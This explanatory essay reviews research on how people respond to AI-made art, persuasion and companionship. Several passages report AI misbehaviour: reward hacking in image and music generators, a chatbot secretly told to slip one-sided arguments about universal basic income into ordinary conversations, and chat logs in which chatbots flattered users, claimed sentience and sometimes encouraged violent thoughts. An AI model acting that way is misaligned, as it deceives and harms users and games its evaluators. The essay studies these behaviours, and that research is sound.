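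This raises a problem for blind tests, because readers who aren't told who wrote a text can still guess. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read argues that they guess first and then prefer whichever text they think is human. Porter and Machery's readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or AI only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. They evidently noticed a difference, but they took clear, simple poems for human work and difficult ones for machine errors. Read expects preferences to change as people learn to recognize AI writing, and thinks readers might one day like clumsy sentences because they suggest a human author.

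Read's explanation probably accounts for some of AI's success in blind tests, but *Bot or not* suggests that it doesn't account for all of it. In the first experiment, the researchers told readers who the author was, sometimes falsely, so the readers didn't need to guess. They still rated the AI's stories higher on average. Unless many of them disbelieved what they were told, they must have liked something in the text itself.

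It is also unclear how much the label changes what people do. Johnson and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4 write a story in the style of an acclaimed author and told some readers that it was AI-generated. People said they preferred human stories, but most spent as much time and money on the story whichever label it had. Publishers seem to take the label more seriously. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost book deals after being accused of using AI.

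### Ted Chiang's argument about choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks you can't tell what AI lacks from the text alone. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) proposes that art "results from making a lot of choices". A 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices, while someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100. The AI has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which is bland, or by copying one writer's choices, which is derivative.

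Chiang allows for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his prompts and altering the results, and exhibited 20 of them. Chiang thinks someone who revises this much can deserve to be called an artist. Selection alone would have added few choices by Chiang's count, because picking one image from 5,000 takes about as much information as 12 yes-or-no decisions.

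One reply is that the number of choices is a poor guide to whether something is art. Marcel Duchamp exhibited a snow shovel from a hardware store, and many museums would be glad to have it. Mounk objects more broadly that how a mind works doesn't determine what it can produce. Shakespeare's sonnets came from neurons exchanging signals, and people don't think less of them for that. He argues that if a program writes a poem as moving as one of Whitman's, denying that the program is intelligent doesn't make the poem less moving.

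The fine-tuning experiment is harder for Chiang to dismiss. It used the kind of imitation he considers uninteresting, and trained writers slightly preferred the results to the work of other trained writers. Chiang could answer that the human passages were imitations too. The study of self-published novels also gives him some evidence that AI fiction is derivative. Among top-selling books, the AI-heavy ones reused more rare phrases from earlier books. But those that reused more also earned more, so many readers evidently don't mind.

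Chiang also argues that a novel is an act of communication between a particular person and a reader. He compares it to an apology, which is valuable because the person is sorry, however ordinary the words, and to a child's fan letter, which matters to an athlete because the child meant it. He thinks ChatGPT can't do this because it has nothing it wants to communicate. Mounk disagrees with Chiang about much else, but he accepts a version of this argument and thinks people's preference for art they believe humans made may be permanent.

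### Whether the label penalty is a ceiling

If readers value both the text and the fact that a person wrote it, AI can improve only the text. Suppose a reader would give a story 5 out of 10 for its text and another point because a human wrote it. The reader would still rate an AI story higher if its text were worth 7, even knowing that AI wrote it. A fixed penalty lowers the rating of every AI work, but it sets no upper limit on how strongly readers respond to better work.

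Some of the penalty may also be temporary. People who expect AI stories to be bad may read them less generously, and that should change if the stories keep turning out to be good. Berg's explanation is instead that readers see work as less authentic when they believe AI was involved, which better writing wouldn't fix. Repeating the same test over several years could help separate the two explanations, because a penalty based on low expectations should shrink as AI improves.

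The penalty would be a true ceiling for works that people value mostly for who made them. People hardly ever value banner advertisements or study music that way, and for thrillers it probably depends on the reader. But readers of a memoir about surviving a famine want to know that somebody really went hungry, and an AI could meet that demand only by lying about who wrote the book.

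## Novelty, habituation and stimuli designed to exceed natural ones

Comparing AI's work with human work can't show how strongly people can respond. If the best songs and novels already give listeners and readers nearly all the pleasure they can feel, even an AI far more gifted than any composer or novelist could add little. One way to find out whether stronger responses are possible is to try to design a stimulus that outdoes any natural one.

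### Eggs too big to be real

The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that some birds would rather sit on a giant, bright blue plaster egg than on their own eggs. He made dummies that exaggerated features of a natural object, such as its size or color, and watched whether animals preferred the dummy or the real object. Biologists call a dummy that animals prefer to the real object a supernormal stimulus.

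A likely explanation is that preferring bigger eggs usually benefited birds. They never found eggs the size of a football in their nests, so there was no selection against preferring eggs that large. As a result, the birds responded most strongly to eggs bigger than any they would encounter in nature.

People may have similar open-ended preferences, and junk food is a common example. But artists have been exaggerating for thousands of years. Cartoon characters have enormous eyes, and characters in thrillers face more danger in a week than most people do in a lifetime. Existing art may already appeal to these preferences more strongly than nature does, so an AI whose work was more appealing than natural sights and sounds would not necessarily surpass human artists.

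### Images built for a single neuron

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) replaced Tinbergen's guesswork with a computer search. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, explains the general method, which in their experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers recorded neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while macaque monkeys looked at pictures.
2. They took an artificial neural network that could recognize objects, and fitted a formula that predicted each neuron's firing rate from the activity inside the network.
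3. A program repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the predicted firing rate of a chosen neuron.
4. The researchers showed the finished image to the monkey and measured how much the neuron actually fired.

The targeted neurons fired about 40% more than they did for natural images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024), which reused the recordings, describes the pictures that produced this increase as abstract patterns without nameable objects.

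Forty percent is probably less than the neurons' maximum. When Ren and Bashivan tested such formulas, the predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.6 in 85% of neurons for natural images, but in only 38% for synthetic ones. The search depended on predictions for synthetic images, where they were less accurate, so a better model might have found stronger images. However, the "natural" pictures were computer-rendered objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and a search through millions of photographs might have found natural images that closed some of the gap.

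Another method measures the brain's response directly instead of predicting it. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, a 2026 study of monkeys, an optimizer showed each image for a tenth of a second, used a neuron's firing rate as the score, and then proposed new images based on the highest-scoring ones. There was no reward model whose errors the search could exploit. Recording from single neurons requires electrodes in the brain. *MindPilot* (2026) instead steers an image generator with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. It came closer to its targets than random selection did, but those targets were patterns of brain activity, not how much people liked the pictures.

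### A test on the human amygdala

The amygdala is a brain region involved in emotion, which makes it a more interesting target for art than V4. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of eight people to build a model that predicted how strongly any image would activate the amygdala. They then altered 65 photographs with almost no predicted effect until the predicted response was close to its highest. Most of the altered images showed human faces with strong expressions, such as open-mouthed smiles.

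When six new people viewed these images in a scanner, the designed images activated the amygdala more than the original photographs did. But they activated it no more than the 65 most promising photographs from a collection of 72,000 ordinary ones.

This could mean that ordinary photographs of faces already bring the amygdala close to its strongest possible response to a still picture. The study's methods could also explain the result. The model averaged over eight people, six viewers are too few to reveal a small advantage, and the researchers stopped each search at 95% of the predicted gain because images from longer searches tended to look alike. They expect better models to raise the limit, and report that in their earlier work, images tailored to one person sometimes produced stronger responses in visual areas than images made for everybody.

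### Sentences that excite the language network

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues did something similar with text. The language network is a set of brain areas, mostly on the left side, that people use to understand and produce language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicted the network's response to a sentence from how GPT2-XL, an early language model, represented it.

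They used the formula to score about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other sources. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted response ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). They then showed both sets to new people, along with ordinary sentences. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was a drive sentence, and "We were sitting on the couch" was a suppress sentence.

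| Experiment | New readers | Drive sentences, compared with ordinary ones | Suppress sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed together | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Each type in its own block | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The effect was in the same direction in both experiments, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the set-up. Readers may have become used to odd sentences when they saw many in a row, but this is only a guess, because the experiments also used different people and different analyses.

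The drive sentences activated the network more than the average sentence did, which is much easier than exceeding the best sentence. The researchers also found these sentences through a search rather than designing them. When they had a program rewrite random sentences to raise the predicted response, the results activated the network 57% more than ordinary sentences in two readers, apparently a smaller increase than the drive sentences produced. Many of the rewritten sentences were close to lists of words.

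### Why a stronger response in the brain isn't more pleasure

Few people would want to read a novel made of the sentences chosen to drive the strongest responses in the brain's language network. The network seems to respond most when a sentence is recognizable as language but hard to process. Tuckute and colleagues found the strongest responses to sentences that were moderately grammatical and plausible, and weaker ones to both gibberish and smooth, ordinary prose. Responses were also slightly weaker to sentences that were positive or easy to picture, and the sentences chosen to suppress responses included "That is such a beautiful picture!"

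Pictures that produce more activity in the visual system may even be slightly less enjoyable. Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025), in *Less is more*, combined brain scans of four people looking at nearly 5,000 images with enjoyment ratings of the same images by 1,118 others. In most of the visual regions they examined, images that produced more activity had slightly lower ratings. Tang and colleagues suggest that pleasure evolved partly as a signal that the brain is saving energy.

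The correlations were tiny, however. The largest was −0.10, in an area that responds to places, where activity accounted for about 1% of the differences in liking. The better conclusion is that visual activity barely predicts enjoyment in either direction. Amygdala activity is also ambiguous, since both frightening and happy faces can produce it.

None of these experiments measured influence either. A sentence can strongly activate the language network because it is confusing, and a confusing sentence is unlikely to change how someone votes. The neural control experiments do show that the most stimulating input for a brain area can lie outside what people normally see or read. An artist or a persuader would need the same to be true of the response they want to produce.

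### Optimizing for clicks and enjoyment

Advertisers can optimize directly for what people do. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a language model proposed variations on human-written advertising messages. A second model, trained on the results of past campaigns, ranked them and guided one round of refinement. The researchers then tested 50 messages on real users, gradually moving traffic away from the weak ones. AI had refined all of the top six, and the best of these got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written message.

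A winner picked from so many candidates is usually partly lucky, so its lead might shrink in a second test. Gains across a whole business can be much smaller. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding click-optimized images to an online store raised the click-through rate by 2% (from 5% to 5.1%, for example), measured over more than 60 million views.

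In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a small music model on piano pieces. They then used reinforcement learning, on 64 ten-second excerpts at a time, to raise the enjoyment that a reward model from Meta predicted for the music model's output. A penalty kept the music model from drifting too far from its original style. The reinforcement learning took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

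Fourteen computer scientists then rated excerpts from before and after optimization, without knowing which was which. The optimized music scored about 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale. It had more notes, fewer pauses and more variation in loudness.

This is a real gain, but from a low starting point, since some of the original model's outputs were nearly empty. The reward model often scored the optimized excerpts above recordings by professional pianists, including Vladimir Ashkenazy playing a Chopin waltz (7.60) and Keith Jarrett (7.12). Jonason and colleagues take this as a sign of the reward model's limits. A model that scores ten-second excerpts can't assess whether a melody returns to good effect three minutes later.

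### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Optimizing harder against a reward model eventually stops helping. When Jonason and colleagues trained for five times as long and removed the penalty, predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became much more alike.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image-generation model on a score that predicts human preferences. The pictures became garishly colorful and unrealistic, and training on any of the scores they tried produced faults such as duplicated limbs and twisted tennis rackets. The researchers then collected 202 pairs of pictures, pairing a clean picture with one that had visible faults. The preference score was higher for the clean picture in only 53% of the pairs. Aesthetic Score, another popular measure, was higher for the clean picture in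 42%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as the point where scores go up while people judge the images to be worse. Automatic scores that aren't being optimized can sometimes reveal it. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), unrestrained optimization of an aesthetic score steadily lowered two other preference scores.

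A simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose people's liking for a picture depends on its colorfulness, c, like this:

liking = 12c − c²

Liking peaks at 36, when the color level c is 6. Suppose a reward model is trained only on fairly dull pictures, with c between 1 and 3. Liking rises from 11 to 27 in that range, so the model learns that each extra step of color adds about 8 points. It will predict a score of 99 for a picture with c = 12, which people would actually rate at 0.

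The bird on the plaster egg made much the same mistake when it applied a rule that worked for ordinary eggs to one far outside the normal range. But an artist who finds an exaggeration that people really enjoy has made no mistake, because their enjoyment was the goal. Overoptimization therefore comes from the limits of the judge rather than those of the audience.

The limit depends on the quality of the judge. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to build a judge that picked the clean picture in 80% of the pairs. Adding it to training made pictures more realistic, though it sometimes lowered their scores for beauty. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million human votes. Even with that much data, the developers added a separate penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they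 had seen in their image models.

### The inverted U

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought liking depends on two opposing processes. As people get used to something, it becomes easier to take in and more pleasant, but also more tedious. Together these processes can produce an inverted U, in which people most like works that are moderately new or complex. Most adults, for example, find a nursery rhyme too simple and a piece with no recognizable pattern too hard to follow.

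*The association between liking, learning and creativity in music* (2024) cites examples of this pattern in music and pictures, but notes that researchers still debate how universal it is. *Null effect of perceived drum pattern complexity on the experience of groove* (2024) found no inverted-U relationship between the complexity of drum patterns and people's urge to move. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (2024) reports that some studies of visual art find that liking falls as complexity rises, some find that it rises, and some find an inverted U.

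Differences between people may explain part of the disagreement. *Predictive coding in musical anhedonia* (2024) found that the listeners who get the most pleasure from music liked drum patterns more as complexity increased, with no downturn. It also cites earlier work in which musically trained people preferred more complex harmonies than untrained people. The peak can evidently shift, possibly through training.

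Where the inverted U holds, an artist can't keep raising the response just by adding more of one property, such as complexity. The curve doesn't limit how high the peak can be, and one song can be far better than another that is equally complex and equally unfamiliar.

### Getting used to a formula

A work can also lose its effect because people have met too many like it. Psychologists call the weakening of a response with repetition "habituation." Tuckute and colleagues showed each reader every sentence only once, partly because it is hard to hold people's attention when material repeats.

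Suppose a reader rates the first story written to a formula 8 out of 10, and rates each later one 10% lower than the one before. The tenth story gets 3.1, and the ten together average 5.2. Ten varied stories rated 6 each would give the reader more pleasure overall, although the formula would score higher in any test in which each person reads only one story.

Current training methods seem likely to make this problem worse. A reward model that scores one piece at a time doesn't reward variety across pieces, and the more strongly Jonason and colleagues optimized for their model's scores, the less varied the output became. The sameness readers noticed in AI fiction may have a similar cause. Developers could instead reward whole collections of work, or measure enjoyment after a month of listening. Either would be slower and more expensive, but nothing about human listeners rules it out.

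Habituation probably limits how long any single superstimulus could stay effective. A sound that thrilled audiences when it was new may barely register once every advertisement uses it. The strength of the response depends on what the audience has already heard, so an AI that spread a successful style everywhere would wear it out faster and, like human artists, would have to keep inventing new ones.

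### One song, eight histories

Even a song that people love may fail to become a hit. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used the songs' popularity in this group as a measure of quality. They randomly assigned the other participants to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with zero downloads in every world, so the researchers could compare how the same songs fared in eight separate groups of similar listeners.

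Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, since a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

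Salganik and colleagues conclude that there are limits on predicting hits "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". These limits exist because early choices, which are partly random, influence later ones. Even an AI with a perfect model of every listener's taste could not predict which songs the first few hundred visitors would happen to try.

This is a limit on how many people a song reaches, and it leaves open how much a song can move those who hear it. It also doesn't show that quality is unimportant, since all 48 songs came from little-known bands, and a song far better than any of them might have won in all eight worlds.

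Anyone trying to engineer a hit could also make many attempts. Suppose a typical song has a 2% chance of success and a better songwriter can raise that to 6%. Most of the better songwriter's songs will still fail, but if the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one hit from 30 songs rises from 45% to 84%. An AI can write 30 songs in an afternoon, although they would compete for the same listeners.

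Someone could also fake the early downloads. The experiment didn't test this, but its results suggest that fake popularity could attract real listeners, at least for songs that aren't terrible. A person with thousands of automated accounts might gain more by faking downloads than by improving the song.

The market experiment also suggests a problem with training an AI to write music from sales charts. The charts record only one of the ways the market could have gone, so the model would learn partly from luck and copy accidental features of songs that happened to become popular. Ratings from people who can't see one another's choices would be a better guide to what listeners enjoy, though they would predict sales less well.

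## Persuasion over months of ordinary use

Neither a song nor an argument can influence someone who never hears it. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to have the conversation, so nearly everyone in the treatment group heard the argument. In ordinary use, people choose what to talk about, and most of their questions to a chatbot have nothing to do with the views someone else might want to change.

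### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then has to accept it:

chance of changing a mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

*John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, sets out his rules for each step. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. They also know enough to notice when a message conflicts with their values, so they are better at resisting it. If very attentive people receive 90% of messages but accept only 10% of those, a typical message persuades 9% of them. If moderately attentive people receive 50% and accept 40% of those, it persuades 20%.

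The evidence for the rule about receiving is stronger. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used surveys from Canada's 1988 election, which was mostly about free trade with the United States. About 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who knew, the more aware were no more likely to form opinions that matched their values. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, defended his model but conceded he had paid too little attention to opinions that leaders can't easily shape, such as hatred of taxes. He also cited evidence that voters repeat their party's positions in surveys without giving them much weight when they vote.

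Almost everyone in a paid experiment receives the message, so these experiments measure only whether people accept it. We can learn little from them about how many people an AI could persuade when nobody has to listen.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured both steps in the field experiment they report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight:

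- 1,422 people had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their own view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone.
- 1,106 had the same chatbot without those instructions.
- 632 also had the ordinary chatbot, and at the end had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view on UBI.

The chatbot's hidden instructions were to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add a sentence or two for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week about anything they liked.

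| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Increase in ratings of the AI as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

Eight weeks of hidden arguments had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. The 1-percentage-point change in support for monthly payments could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

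### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Many people in the hidden-argument group never saw the chatbot mention UBI. It did so in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

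UBI was easy to bring up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms. Only about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

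Some people never heard the assigned argument, but that explains only part of the gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Failure to hear the message therefore roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the message reduced it by a further factor of about five.

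The chatbots could persuade people about UBI when they argued openly. In a separate test with paid volunteers, a single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its advanced model. But the hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

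Timing also favored the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some people had last seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the AI a chance to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the hidden argument was 0.14 SD. This suggests part of the effect had faded for everyone else, as the effects of single conversations did in the contest with expert humans. However, people who ask about money the day before a survey may also differ from the rest in other ways.

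The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. This is weak evidence about repetition because the two groups differed by only about one brief mention, and nobody has yet tested a much larger number, such as 50. If every mention had the same effect, the two groups' views would differ by roughly 0.03 SD, which is too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

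### What a determined company could do

Participants whose chatbot made the hidden arguments rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them than participants with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. They also said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. All four differences were between 0.11 and 0.13 SD, so the hidden arguments changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than three times as much as their opinion of UBI. Participants didn't use the chatbot any less during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it.

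A company could have its chatbot argue harder, but it would probably lose more users. Velez and colleagues took opening messages that the chatbot had answered with a hidden argument and generated a second reply to each, using the instructions for open persuasion. A reward model scored the hidden-argument replies 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. Outsiders could also catch a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers had become more political.

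The researchers think their design made hidden persuasion easier than usual in some ways. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to UBI, so party loyalty gave people less reason to resist. The payments and added economic topics also created opportunities for persuasion that an ordinary service might not have. The researchers expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

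Other features of the experiment could make its estimate too low. The researchers gave the models deliberately restrained instructions and no biased sources, and they didn't use post-training to make the models more persuasive. Participants had known the chatbot for only four weeks before the arguments began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. A company's users would trust its assistant more if they had relied on it for years. In the experiment, the effect was 0.060 SD among people who already trusted the service and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

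### What human campaigns achieve

A tiny effect is normal for political campaigns. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. They concluded that mail, phone calls, advertisements and home visits had, on average, zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months before an election persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

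Zaller's two steps help explain this. Voters who talk to a canvasser on the doorstep almost certainly receive the message, unlike those who throw away a leaflet. Yet the average effect of such visits in Kalla and Broockman's own experiments was still zero. They think that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and that most of them choose by party label.

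Persuasion worked better without party labels. In ballot-measure campaigns, where people vote on a policy, contact changed votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points (pp). The hidden arguments about UBI seem to have done no better than an ordinary ballot-measure leaflet, although the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Contact more than two months before a general election shifted choices by about 2 pp at first, but the effect disappeared before the vote.

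Campaigns can also do better by finding out who is persuadable. Kalla and Broockman describe a canvassing organization that ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find which groups of voters responded, then concentrated on those groups. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. An AI that could run such experiments cheaply might improve a campaign a lot without being any better at conversation.

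### The price of a conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated what it costs to get voters to talk to a chatbot. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the videos each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

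They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook-style advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey volunteers | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that each conversation has the lasting 5-percentage-point effect measured in the experiment, so 20 conversations persuade one voter. The researchers estimated that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the paper puts the cost for chatbots at $48 to $75.

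The chatbots' advantage depends on the assumption that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect when people see them at home. People pay less attention there than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain, and used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would mean that an advertisement persuades about one viewer in 140. At about five cents per YouTube view, advertisements would then cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The researchers didn't reduce the chatbots' effect, though they noticed that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey volunteers did.

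It is also hard to get people to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement, only 73 wrote two or more messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes. Newer chatbots did better than campaign advertisements in the 2026 comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le, so the cost per persuaded voter has probably fallen. But better arguments from the chatbot don't make people more likely to click on the advertisement.

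### When people come looking for the conversation

People who use AI for company or emotional support create opportunities for it to influence them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products designed for companionship.

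Other figures vary with the question asked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 52% of teenagers said they regularly used it for company. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, personal advice or companionship. That is several times the share that involved elections just before the midterms.

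Being good company is a large part of what people call charisma. Charisma is hard to define, but researchers can measure how warm people find a speaker and how well understood they feel. Researchers can also vary an AI's warmth while keeping most other things the same.

### How much warmth people want

Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth of the model Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a pattern of activity inside a language model that corresponds to a particular trait. Adding the vector made the model joke more, show more interest in the user and claim to have feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They created five versions, from coldest to warmest, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 people to one. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

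The most appealing version was moderately warm. The warmest was less appealing, perhaps because people find it unsettling when a machine shows too much emotion. This is another inverted U, and typical chatbots released in 2025 were already fairly close to the peak. A developer therefore can't keep making a chatbot more charming by increasing its warmth. But the experiment varied only one trait, in the same way for everyone. A more capable AI might switch between warm and brisk to suit the moment, as charming people do.

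The appeal of the warm versions also shrank over time. In the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. People had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Participants grew more attached to the AI over the month, even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Each week they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. These ratings rose, and rose faster with warmer versions of the AI, although participants felt less and less understood. At the end, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once.

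Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting increased while their enjoyment decreased. Coincidence alone could produce a figure this high. Sadness increased for 68% of people and enjoyment decreased for 41%, so 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated. Better evidence comes from comparing randomly assigned groups, where about one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one.

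Four weeks with a warm version of a chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or well-being. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

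Such trials may miss the people most at risk, because they assign a companion to people who might never have wanted one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which people who used a chatbot longer each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it. But participants decided how long to use it, so dependence may have caused the heavy use, or loneliness may have caused both.

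### Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade

The month with a warm AI did change one belief. Participants' belief that AI systems in general are conscious rose by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, while a single conversation had no such effect. The researchers hadn't told the AI to argue for this. The warm versions' claims to have feelings may have persuaded some people, or people may have found it harder to think of a friendly companion as a machine.

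This is the clearest sign in these trials that a relationship with an AI can shift opinions slowly, but the belief was about the AI itself. Someone who comes to think a chatbot has feelings won't necessarily adopt its view on taxes. *Tailored to you* (2026) comes a little closer to the question, with 992 people asking a language model for advice every day for five days. Personalized versions, which used earlier conversations or survey answers, changed how people sought advice and shared information. However, memory of past conversations had little effect on enjoyment or attachment in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

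A direct test would have people spend months with either a warm or a cold AI, then have both versions make the same case on an unrelated subject. If the warm version persuaded more people, a company could increase its influence just by making its AI pleasant to talk to over a long period. No trial described here ran this test.

### Delusions that chatbots reinforced

Some people have come to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with chatbots. Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, talked of killing its employees, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another wrote as a prophet and tried to found a church.

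The logs contain 391,562 messages, so the researchers had an AI classify them and checked a sample by hand. They found signs of sycophancy, meaning flattering users and agreeing with them, in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

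Users in these logs could become attached to a particular chatbot personality. One user got a message from the chatbot meant to preserve its character, then kept revising the message and pasting it into new conversations.

These logs can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed. The logs also can't show how unusual the chatbots' behavior was, because the study didn't include ordinary conversations for comparison. A chatbot might flatter nearly as much in conversations that harm nobody.

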